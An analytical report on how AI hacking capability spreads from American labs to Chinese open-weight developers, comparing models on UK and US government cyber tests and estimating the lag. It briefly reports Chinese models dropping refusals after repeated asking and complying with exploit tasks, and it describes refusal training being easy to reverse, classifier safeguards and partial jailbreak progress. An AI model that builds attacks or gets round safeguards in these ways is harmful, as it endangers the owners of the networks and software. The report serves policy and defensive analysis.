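# The spread of offensive cyber capability from frontier AI labs to Chinese open-weight developers

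## What is spreading, and from whom to whom?

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find flaws in software, write exploits (programs or inputs that let an attacker take advantage of a flaw), and break into computer networks. For decades, only a fairly small number of trained people had it. During 2026, general-purpose AI models built mostly to write code and do office work acquired a large share of it. The strongest models came from American companies, which limit who may use them for hacking. Chinese companies are some months behind and publish many of their models for anyone to download.

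Diffusion means the spread of a capability from those who first had it to others, by any route. Here it happens in two stages. First, a Chinese developer reaches a given level of capability, by learning from American models, by its own work or by both. Once it publishes the resulting model, everyone else has that capability too, including ransomware gangs, hospital IT departments and governments with no AI industry of their own. The distinction matters because a measure that slows one stage may not affect the other.

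### Weights, and why publication is final

An AI model is physically a very large file of numbers, called weights. The model learns these billions of values in training, and they effectively make it up (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it.

With a closed model, the developer keeps the file, and customers send requests to a server that the developer or a partner runs. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, filter requests, ban accounts and fix flaws found in its safeguards. It can also switch the model off, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it suspended two of its newest models after a US government order. Anthropic later restored them.

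An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights online. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, lists the benefits of such models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A hospital or bank can run one without sending data to its developer. Users can adapt it to their own tasks and pay only for the computing, and no provider can change or retire the model they rely on. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, is impossible without the weights.

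The drawback of publishing a model's weights is that the developer permanently loses the control over access that monitoring, filtering and account bans require. Training the model to refuse harmful requests is a safeguard that remains in the published weights, but AISI notes that a person with the weights can often reverse it easily. A developer that regrets the release can take down its own download page, but copies that other people have made will keep working.

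Anyone can download the largest Chinese open-weight models, but most people can't run them on their own hardware. These models now have around three trillion weights. Even when heavily compressed to half a byte per weight, a model that size takes up about 1.5 terabytes and needs a rack of AI chips to run. A teenager with a laptop would have to rent access through a hosting company, while a criminal group with money can buy or rent the hardware and use the model without anyone's oversight.

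### Finding a flaw, exploiting it, breaking in

"Hacking" covers several skills, and models have improved at some more than others. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI distinguishes vulnerability discovery from exploit development. Discovery means finding a weakness, for instance by reading code for a line that could corrupt the computer's memory. Exploit development means working out the exact input that uses a known weakness to crash the program or, worse, make it run the attacker's commands.

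*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model finds vulnerabilities. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model an instruction amounting to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." Beforehand, they had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, then assigned a separate copy of the model to each file, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy read the code, guessed where a vulnerability might be and ran the program to test the guess. A final copy checked whether the reported bug was real and worth attention.

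This procedure found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The code that tracks which network data has arrived checked the end of an acknowledged range but never its start. An attacker could place the start so far away that a 32-bit comparison overflowed, which made one number test as both below and above the same stretch of data. The system then wrote to a memory address that did not exist and crashed. A thousand runs over OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

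A software flaw is often hard to turn into a usable attack. The same model found a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a video library that nearly every major video service relies on, but Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could easily build a working exploit from it. The model also found a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but failed to exploit it. It succeeded in a web browser, where it chained four vulnerabilities to escape the two layers of isolation meant to contain a malicious page. According to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic was most worried that the model both turned flaws into small building blocks of control and assembled them into complete attacks.

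Intrusion is the longer job that includes the exploit. The attacker surveys a network, gets a foothold, steals credentials, and moves from machine to machine until they reach the target. Testers measure this by having a model attempt a multi-step attack on a simulated network, called a cyber range. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

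Security researchers also distinguish between zero-days, which are flaws the software's maintainers have yet to discover, and N-days, which the maintainers have disclosed and patched but which remain on the many machines still running the old version. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that N-days are in some ways more dangerous, because the patch shows attackers where the bug was. A model that can quickly write exploits for known flaws is therefore a threat even if it never finds a new one.

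Defenders need every one of these skills. A maintainer cannot patch a bug before someone finds it, and a working exploit is the best proof that a bug report describes a real danger. Firms also hire specialists to test their networks by trying to break into them. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models did a year's worth of this testing in under three weeks. Carlini and colleagues add that the improvements that make a model better at exploiting code also make it better at repairing it. They compare AI to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it breaks. People once feared that fuzzers would mostly help attackers. Fuzzers did help attackers, but they are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect the same to happen with AI eventually, but concede that attackers could have the advantage in the meantime.

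### The companies

Three American companies matter most: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). All three keep the weights of their leading models closed.

OpenAI's most relevant release is GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the company's first model to reach that level. A model is Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-protected real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a broad goal. OpenAI sells Astra widely but limits its most advanced cyber functions to approved testers and defenders. There is less information about Google, but Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst firm's note,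 lists it with Anthropic and OpenAI as keeping its most cyber-capable configurations behind a separate access tier.

The Chinese models that outside testers take most seriously for hacking come from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. In mid-2026, AISI chose to examine DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, as the open-weight models most likely to lead. It found that GLM-5.2 was the stronger of the two. GLM-5.2 had already caused a stir in the United States. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that well-known Silicon Valley figures had praised it, and that people disagreed about how quickly China was catching up, though hardly anyone doubted that it was.

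Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3 over the summer and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the newer model as K3 with far more post-training. Post-training is all the training that follows the initial run on general text. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training strengthens behaviour that scores well.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, publishes many of its Qwen models. MiniMax and StepFun, two Shanghai startups, also publish models. AISI's mid-2026 comparison included none of the three.

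The "frontier" means the most capable models at a given date. The term may or may not include models that only vetted customers can use, or models that nobody outside the company has seen, and the choice changes any estimate of how far behind the Chinese developers are.

### Three routes

**Obtaining the weights.** The most direct way to acquire a model's skills is to get a copy of its weights. Anyone can download the weights of a published model, but getting those of a closed model takes a break-in, a leak or a bribed employee. Whoever gets them has the full capability at once, without the filters that the developer runs around the model. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes how OpenAI responded to Astra's abilities partly by isolating the model more strictly and encrypting its checkpoints, the saved copies of the weights that training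 produces. The American accusations against Chinese developers, however, have not been about obtaining weights.

**Training on outputs.** Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many prompts and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need access to the stronger model's weights, and an ordinary customer account may be enough. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation is unauthorized when it breaks the source company's terms. When Anthropic launched a new generation of models in June 2026, it said it had identified large-scale attempts to extract Claude's capabilities for competing models in "authoritarian countries". It warned that somebody could then release near-frontier abilities without suitable safeguards.

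A company can also develop offensive cyber capability independently, using its own data, methods and compute (the processing power for experiments, training and running models). This route looks more plausible because Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic write that they did not explicitly train their model to hack, and that the ability emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, a Chinese company that sets out to build a model that excels at programming will also get one that hacks well, perhaps without ever having seen an American exploit.

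Kimi K3.1 Pro fits the pattern. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line programming, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's offensive cyber ability, which suggests that the model had a fair amount of it beforehand. This does not show that Moonshot worked unaided, because a model's coding skill can itself come partly from distillation. For the same reason, an American company that blocks every answer containing an exploit may still pass on some of the underlying skill through ordinary programming answers.

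### April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not put the model on general sale. Instead it gave selected organizations access so that they could find and fix flaws in critical software before models of similar ability reached everyone else, an effort described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain such software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

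Mythos Preview improved on Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, mostly in exploitation. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code, and turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more cases. Carlini and colleagues also ran the models against about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-tier scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third tier once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control over what the program does next, on ten separate, fully patched targets. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

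Those figures come from the company that makes the model, so outside tests matter. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and AISI ran both models through The Last Ones. Mythos Preview completed about 22 of the 32 steps on average, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.5 finished the whole attack in two of ten attempts, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that only Mythos Preview had finished it before. AISI later called the two models' gains some of the largest it had seen since its testing began. However, the range had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that completes it can probably take over a small, badly protected network, but the test doesn't show how the model would fare against a bank's defenses.

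Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, and some pointed out that GPT-5.5 seemed just as good as Mythos Preview and had gone on general sale without a catastrophe. Epoch tried to settle the matter by combining public results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit building, into an index that can compare models even when they have not all taken the same tests. Scores on the index had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

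Epoch also explains why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked equal. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while the version that went to Glasswing partners was much stronger. Scores on several older benchmarks were also so near the maximum that they could not distinguish two good models. Most of the measured jump comes from four harder tests, including AISI's ranges. Many of the scores in the index come from the developers' own reports, and the interval is wide. But even its lower end puts the model three months ahead of schedule, and AISI's results also suggest that it is ahead.

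(The seven months is a distance from a trend line. It says nothing about the lag, which is the time between a closed model's release and that of an open-weight model that performs as well on the same test. AISI put that at four to seven months in mid-2026.)

Epoch was less convinced about the new model's ability to find flaws than about its ability to exploit them. At 21 notable organizations, recorded vulnerabilities rated high or critical were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase may be due to the new model, but it may equally be due to spending, since Glasswing paid for a huge amount of searching that earlier models might have done nearly as well. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

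The most telling case is curl, a widely used data-transfer program and one of the most heavily audited pieces of code in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at finding vulnerabilities, perhaps as good as an elite researcher, but that earlier models were already strong. Its advantage there lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which bugs are serious, which still saves a great deal of human time.

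### Mythos and Fable

Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched one model under two names, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic sells it to the public as Fable, with strong safeguards, and to vetted organizations as Mythos, with some of those safeguards lifted.

Fable's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that inspect requests. When they detect cybersecurity work, biology and chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, an older and weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) replies instead of Fable, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that the classifiers would catch harmless requests too. When the classifiers were set to block requests outright, Fable made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive cyber tasks, but those tests involved no attempts to evade the safeguards. A public bounty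 produced no universal jailbreak, a trick that works across many requests, in over 1,000 hours of testing, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks nobody can rule out such jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time.

Access to Mythos has since widened. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that more than 200 companies and governments had Mythos Preview by early June. In August, Anthropic began offering customers Mythos's results without direct access to the model, as described in its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A customer's security tool runs Mythos in the background and returns a list of suggested patches, but the customer cannot ask for an exploit. In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access to security teams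 that pass its checks.

The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, dates from November and works on the same principle, but is much stronger than the spring models. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete simulated attacks, Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 76.3% for the new model, though the test may have changed in between.

Neowin reported that in the spring OpenAI similarly offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, only to defenders of critical infrastructure.

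All of these arrangements depend on the company keeping the weights private. Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so a thief who copied Fable's would also have Mythos. Because Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it cannot offer one version to a bank's security team and a more guarded one to everyone else.

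## How far behind are Chinese open-weight models at hacking?

The best public estimate is four to seven months. AISI published it in July 2026, and after testing a newer Chinese model in December, it said the gap had "broadly held". Chinese models have come closest to American ones at finding bugs. They have lagged further at building exploits and, at least until the autumn, at long attacks that a model must carry out by itself.

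Most of the detailed evidence comes from AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. AISI compares open models with closed ones, and CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. Both cover much the same models, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American.

### AISI's July estimate

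AISI uses two kinds of test. The simpler kind is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each of which calls for a particular skill, such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), breaking into a website or attacking weak cryptography. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 need a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight need an expert with more than ten. Each model got five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which models read and write.)

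The other kind is the cyber range, where a model has to carry out an entire attack. Each model made ten attempts at The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI recorded the average number of steps each model completed.

To work out the lag, AISI then looked for the closed model that had done about as well.

| Open-weight model | Closest match on narrow tasks | Closest match on The Last Ones | Cost of one range attempt |
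|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is 7 months older | about $1.19 |

V4-Pro's result on the range puts it more than seven months behind the frontier, outside the headline estimate of four to seven months. It did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then. The estimate describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two models.

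GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of the range with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then got stuck. AISI could not tell whether it lacked a hacking skill that the next step required or struggled because the task was long. AISI also treats the range result as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks, because it has far fewer ranges than tasks.

AISI's internal tests showed a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, to be the most capable Chinese model to date, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber. The gap therefore seems to have narrowed mostly in the first half of 2026.

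The open models were also much cheaper. An attempt at the range with either Opus model cost roughly $85, which would buy about 70 attempts with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the true costs may differ.

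CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reached nearly the same answer using a method that psychologists developed for grading exams. CAISI gives each model a number for its ability, θ, and each task a number for its difficulty, δ. It assumes that a model solves a task with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), then finds the numbers that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point higher rating multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model rated 400 points higher should solve it ten times out of eleven.

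By this measure, GLM-5.2 matched the cyber ability of Opus 4.6, a model four months older. In general ability it matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, so in June the Chinese lag was shorter in hacking than in general ability. GLM-5.2 was still well behind the best American models. It solved 39% of CAISI's 285 hard hacking puzzles, against 66% for Mythos Preview and 71% for GPT-5.5.

### Did GLM-5.2 match Mythos at finding bugs?

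News coverage a few weeks before AISI's analysis was more dramatic. Hemmadi (2026), in *Chinese AI model catches up to U.S. frontier labs on cybersecurity capabilities*, summarized a Wall Street Journal report that researchers considered GLM-5.2 as good as Mythos at finding bugs, though weaker at other tasks. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, used the claim as a headline and traced it to the Journal and to a test by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software.

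Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) describes that test, which covered a single type of flaw, the insecure direct object reference. A website has this flaw if it fetches a record by its number without checking who is asking, so a logged-in customer can change the number in a request and read a stranger's data. The flaw is common and hard to spot automatically because it comes from a missing check rather than a dangerous line of code.

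Semgrep scored each system by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of reported bugs that are real) and R is recall (the share of real bugs that the system finds). GLM-5.2 scored 39%. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with newer Opus models.

In spite of its title, Semgrep's table contains no result for Mythos. The models also ran in different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it files, runs its commands and collects its answers, and Semgrep's own figures show how much it matters. GPT-5.5 scored 20% in OpenAI's standard coding tool and 61% inside Semgrep's purpose-built pipeline. When the harness alone can triple a score, an 11-point lead between models in different harnesses says little about the models. (Semgrep sells the pipeline, but it was also frank about the limits, describing the result as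 "one task, one dataset, one run".)

The next round of the same test gives another reason for caution. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did about as well as Opus 4.8 in August, which is odd because its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had apparently beaten Opus 4.8 two months earlier. Semgrep was still looking into how much GLM-5.3's scores varied between runs. By then Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna led the test, and Semgrep thought that open and cheaper models had not caught up with them on detection.

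Graphistry, another security company, rated GLM-5.2 highly. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), its test covered cybersecurity investigations, which are mostly defenders' work. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges and tied with some closed models, but Claude Opus solved 35 in Graphistry's own harness.

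The claim is probably still partly true. Mythos Preview's lead over earlier models was much smaller in finding bugs than in exploiting them, so one would expect a follower to catch up in bug-finding first. Iozzo found in *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* that open models trailed Claude Opus on harder targets, but that a good harness removed most of the difference and that GLM-5.1, the version before GLM-5.2, matched Opus throughout.

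AISI placed GLM-5.2 lower because its narrow tasks test exploitation as well as discovery, and its ranges require a model to string dozens of actions together. On CAISI's test of exploit building, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. A model can therefore be about as good as Mythos at spotting a flaw in code but far worse at using it to take over a computer.

Z.ai claims that its next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed this gap. At launch, the company said that cyber ability had "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training, and that the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks, according to Semgrep.

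### What the 32% and 76% for Kimi K3 measure

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which concluded that K3 was better than GLM-5.2 and "significantly below" the leading American models. The most widely repeated figures came from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*: 32.2% for K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2, and an average of 76.2% for American models that the institutes did not name.

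These are scores on ExploitBench, not the share of attacks that worked. ExploitBench is a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. For each vulnerability, the model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can.

A model can capture up to 16 flags for each vulnerability. The easiest are for reaching the flawed code and making it crash. Harder ones are for reading and writing memory at will and for hijacking the program's flow, and the hardest is for arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any command. The score is the percentage of available flags captured across all 41 vulnerabilities. If all 16 flags are available for every vulnerability, there are 656 in total, of which K3 captured about 211 and the average leading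 American model captured about 500.

K3 achieved arbitrary code execution, the highest level on the scale, on none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20. An attacker would care more about this gap than about the percentage scores.

K3's 32% is below the 38% and 41% that CAISI had measured for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The two sets of scores are not perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 got 21% in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint one. But K3 was probably still worse at building exploits than GPT-5.5, which had come out almost three months earlier.

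K3 did better on The Last Ones. It averaged step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models were by then completing it in six or seven out of ten. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had completed it in three out of ten attempts in the spring.

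Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, was the first model of any kind to complete The Last Ones, and K3 completed it 100 days later. But K3 averaged only 17 steps, compared with about 22 for Mythos Preview in April. The average is a better guide than the date of first success to whether two models are equally good, because a first success shows only that an attack is possible.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is an independent evaluation by a security company that ran K3 on its own machines. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the simulated attacks in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. At the end of 2025, every model with a public result on that benchmark had scored zero, and the closed frontier models solved their first attacks in early 2026. On Irregular's hardest tests, which involve finding and exploiting flaws in real software, K3 made progress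 but solved nothing. Irregular thinks open models lack the reliability to turn partial progress into a finished attack more than they lack security knowledge. That also seems the likelier reason GLM-5.2 got stuck at step 11.

ExploitBench can no longer measure how far American models are ahead, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% for the model the company released in September.

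### Kimi K3.1 Pro draws level with June's frontier

*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 8 December 2026) reports that K3's successor did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. No open-weight model had reached this level before.

The first range, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows basic security guidance. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes antivirus software on every machine, cryptographic signatures on network traffic and no weak login methods. The attacker starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and reached step 20 on average. Mythos 5 completed it in two of ten and reached step 19 on average.

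In the harder version, Doing Life Advanced, the attacker starts outside the network with no passwords and only a deliberately vulnerable website to attack. The machines behind the website have up-to-date patches. K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never succeeded, though it reached step 21. The two models made similar progress on average.

Neither model broke into the third range, Zero Energy, in twelve attempts each. AISI planted no route into this network, and a security review found no known way in. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that OpenAI's two newest models broke into it in every run they completed, by finding attack paths AISI had not intended. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched in July, had failed every time. On Zero Energy, K3.1 Pro's result therefore matches those of the best closed models from early summer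 rather than September.

Martin reports that each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42. AISI gave no equivalent figure for Mythos 5. An attacker would also have to pay for failed attempts. If those cost about the same, a break-in would cost around $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the harder version. Failed attempts could well cost more, because a model that gets stuck may keep going until it reaches its limit, which was 200 million tokens per attempt. Either way, the total would be trivial next to the wages of a skilled human attacker.

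AISI used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot serves it, and the model did not refuse any of the work. The earlier Chinese models were hardly more reluctant. V4-Pro sometimes refused a narrow task but agreed when asked a few more times. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests that CAISI sent it, but complied with all ten exploit-building tasks with no stated criminal purpose.

The American models in these comparisons, however, ran with their outer safeguards switched off so that testers could measure their capabilities. The public cannot use them that way. For someone who would never pass Anthropic's or OpenAI's vetting, the lag in what they can use is therefore shorter than the lag in capability, and may not exist.

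### How much can ten attempts show?

Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better at Doing Life. At the usual 95% confidence level, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and two in ten with anything from 3% to 56%, so K3.1 Pro could be much better or much worse than Mythos 5. The average progress of 20 steps against 19 is better evidence that they are close, because it also counts progress made in failed attempts. Zero successes in twelve attempts at Zero Energy is also inconclusive, since a model with a one-in-five chance per attempt would fail all twelve about 7% of the time.

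Like The Last Ones, the new ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They also had no cloud services, which most real companies use. These omissions affect estimates of the danger to real companies more than estimates of the lag, because both models had the same advantage. They would distort the comparison only if one model were much stealthier than the other, which these tests cannot measure.

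The lag probably looks longer than it is, because testers made limited effort to draw out the open models' best performance. AISI did not tune its set-up for GLM-5.2 or V4-Pro, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Iozzo's and Semgrep's results on harnesses suggest the underestimate could be larger, at least for bug-finding. Token limits may also hurt models that use more tokens to make the same progress. In the post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 considers K3 less token-efficient than the American models. However, when AISI raised the limit on its narrow tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed ones.

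Anyone can keep improving an open-weight model for months after testers have finished, so its score at release is closer to a minimum than a closed model's score is.

Public benchmarks have the opposite bias, because a developer can fit its model to them, deliberately or not. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on a private programming test built by CAISI, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

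AISI did not test exploit development in December, which is the most serious gap in the December evidence. K3 had looked weakest at this in July, with no code execution in 41 tries. The new ranges test whether a model can get through a network, which it can often do with stolen passwords, known flaws and configuration mistakes. K3.1 Pro may have caught up at building browser exploits too, and Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.3 show that Chinese developers were making progress on this. But AISI's results are also consistent with K3.1 Pro being well behind Mythos 5 at exploit development, the skill that worried Anthropic most.

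### Counting the months

Even if K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 are exactly equal, the lag between them depends on which release date is used for K3.1 Pro. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Faisal, K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months later, which would be late October. At first it was available only through Moonshot's service, and Moonshot released the weights in November.

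The starting date is also debatable. Epoch AI notes that Mythos 5 improved only modestly on Mythos Preview in cyber tests. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well on the new ranges, the best closed models had reached this level by 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of it since 24 February, according to company documentation cited by scaling01.

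| Starting date | Months until K3.1 Pro's release (late October) | Months until its weights were public (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 released, 9 June | 4.5 | 4.8 to 5.7 |
| Mythos Preview announced, 7 April | about 6.5 | 6.8 to 7.8 |
| Mythos Preview in use at Anthropic, 24 February | about 8 | 8.2 to 9.2 |

So the same two results support a lag of either four and a half months or nine. The fairest single figure is probably a little over five months, from the release of Mythos 5 to the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights, because it uses a comparison that AISI made and ends when the model became available to everyone. A measure of how long Anthropic had the capability before Moonshot did would start in February and end in October or earlier, since Moonshot must also have had its model for some time before release.

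The delay between launching a service and publishing weights used to matter very little. Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Moonshot planned an eleven-day delay for K3. If Chinese companies began to hold weights back for months, the most important choice in measuring their lag would be whether to end the count at the service launch or at the release of the weights.

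K3.1 Pro did slightly better than Mythos 5 on both versions of Doing Life, so a closed model from July or August might have been a closer match. That would make the lag shorter.

It is unclear whether the gap is still narrowing. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, presented the July analysis in his newsletter *Import AI 465* as evidence that it was. The December result falls within the July range, so it is not evidence of further narrowing. However, AISI had warned in July that open models might not repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. K3.1 Pro did repeat it, at least on AISI's cyber ranges, and took no longer than usual.

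### How long until they reach today's best?

All these lags are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago American models reached the Chinese models' level. People often mistake them for what scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap, which is the time Chinese developers need to reach today's best American model.

The lag can be measured as how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, or as how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. If the leader is D points ahead on some scale and gains f points a month, while the follower gains g points a month, the first lag is D/f months and the second is D/g months. They are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate, and the second is longer if the follower improves more slowly.

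scaling01 estimates that scores on Epoch's index of general AI ability have been rising by about 25 points a year for Anthropic and about 13.8 for Moonshot. At those rates, if Anthropic led by five points, it would have passed Moonshot's current score 2.4 months ago, and Moonshot would need 4.3 months to reach Anthropic's current score. Moonshot would still be behind at that point, because Anthropic would have kept improving.

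Using that index, scaling01 estimated that K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind in July. The projected lags were considerably longer. If their overall trend continues, Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a 90% interval of about 9 to 14 months. On its own trend, Moonshot would get there in late December 2026, about eight and a half months after the announcement. K3 appeared less than two months behind on another popular index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but scaling01 thinks that index gives too much weight to agent work and short programming jobs.

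K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges in October, about two months ahead of the Moonshot forecast. The forecast concerned general ability, so this was not a fair test of it, but the result may mean that hacking skill spreads faster than general ability. CAISI's results fit that idea for GLM-5.2, which lagged by four months in cyber and six overall. K3's results don't fit it well, because K3 did very well on general benchmarks but poorly on ExploitBench.

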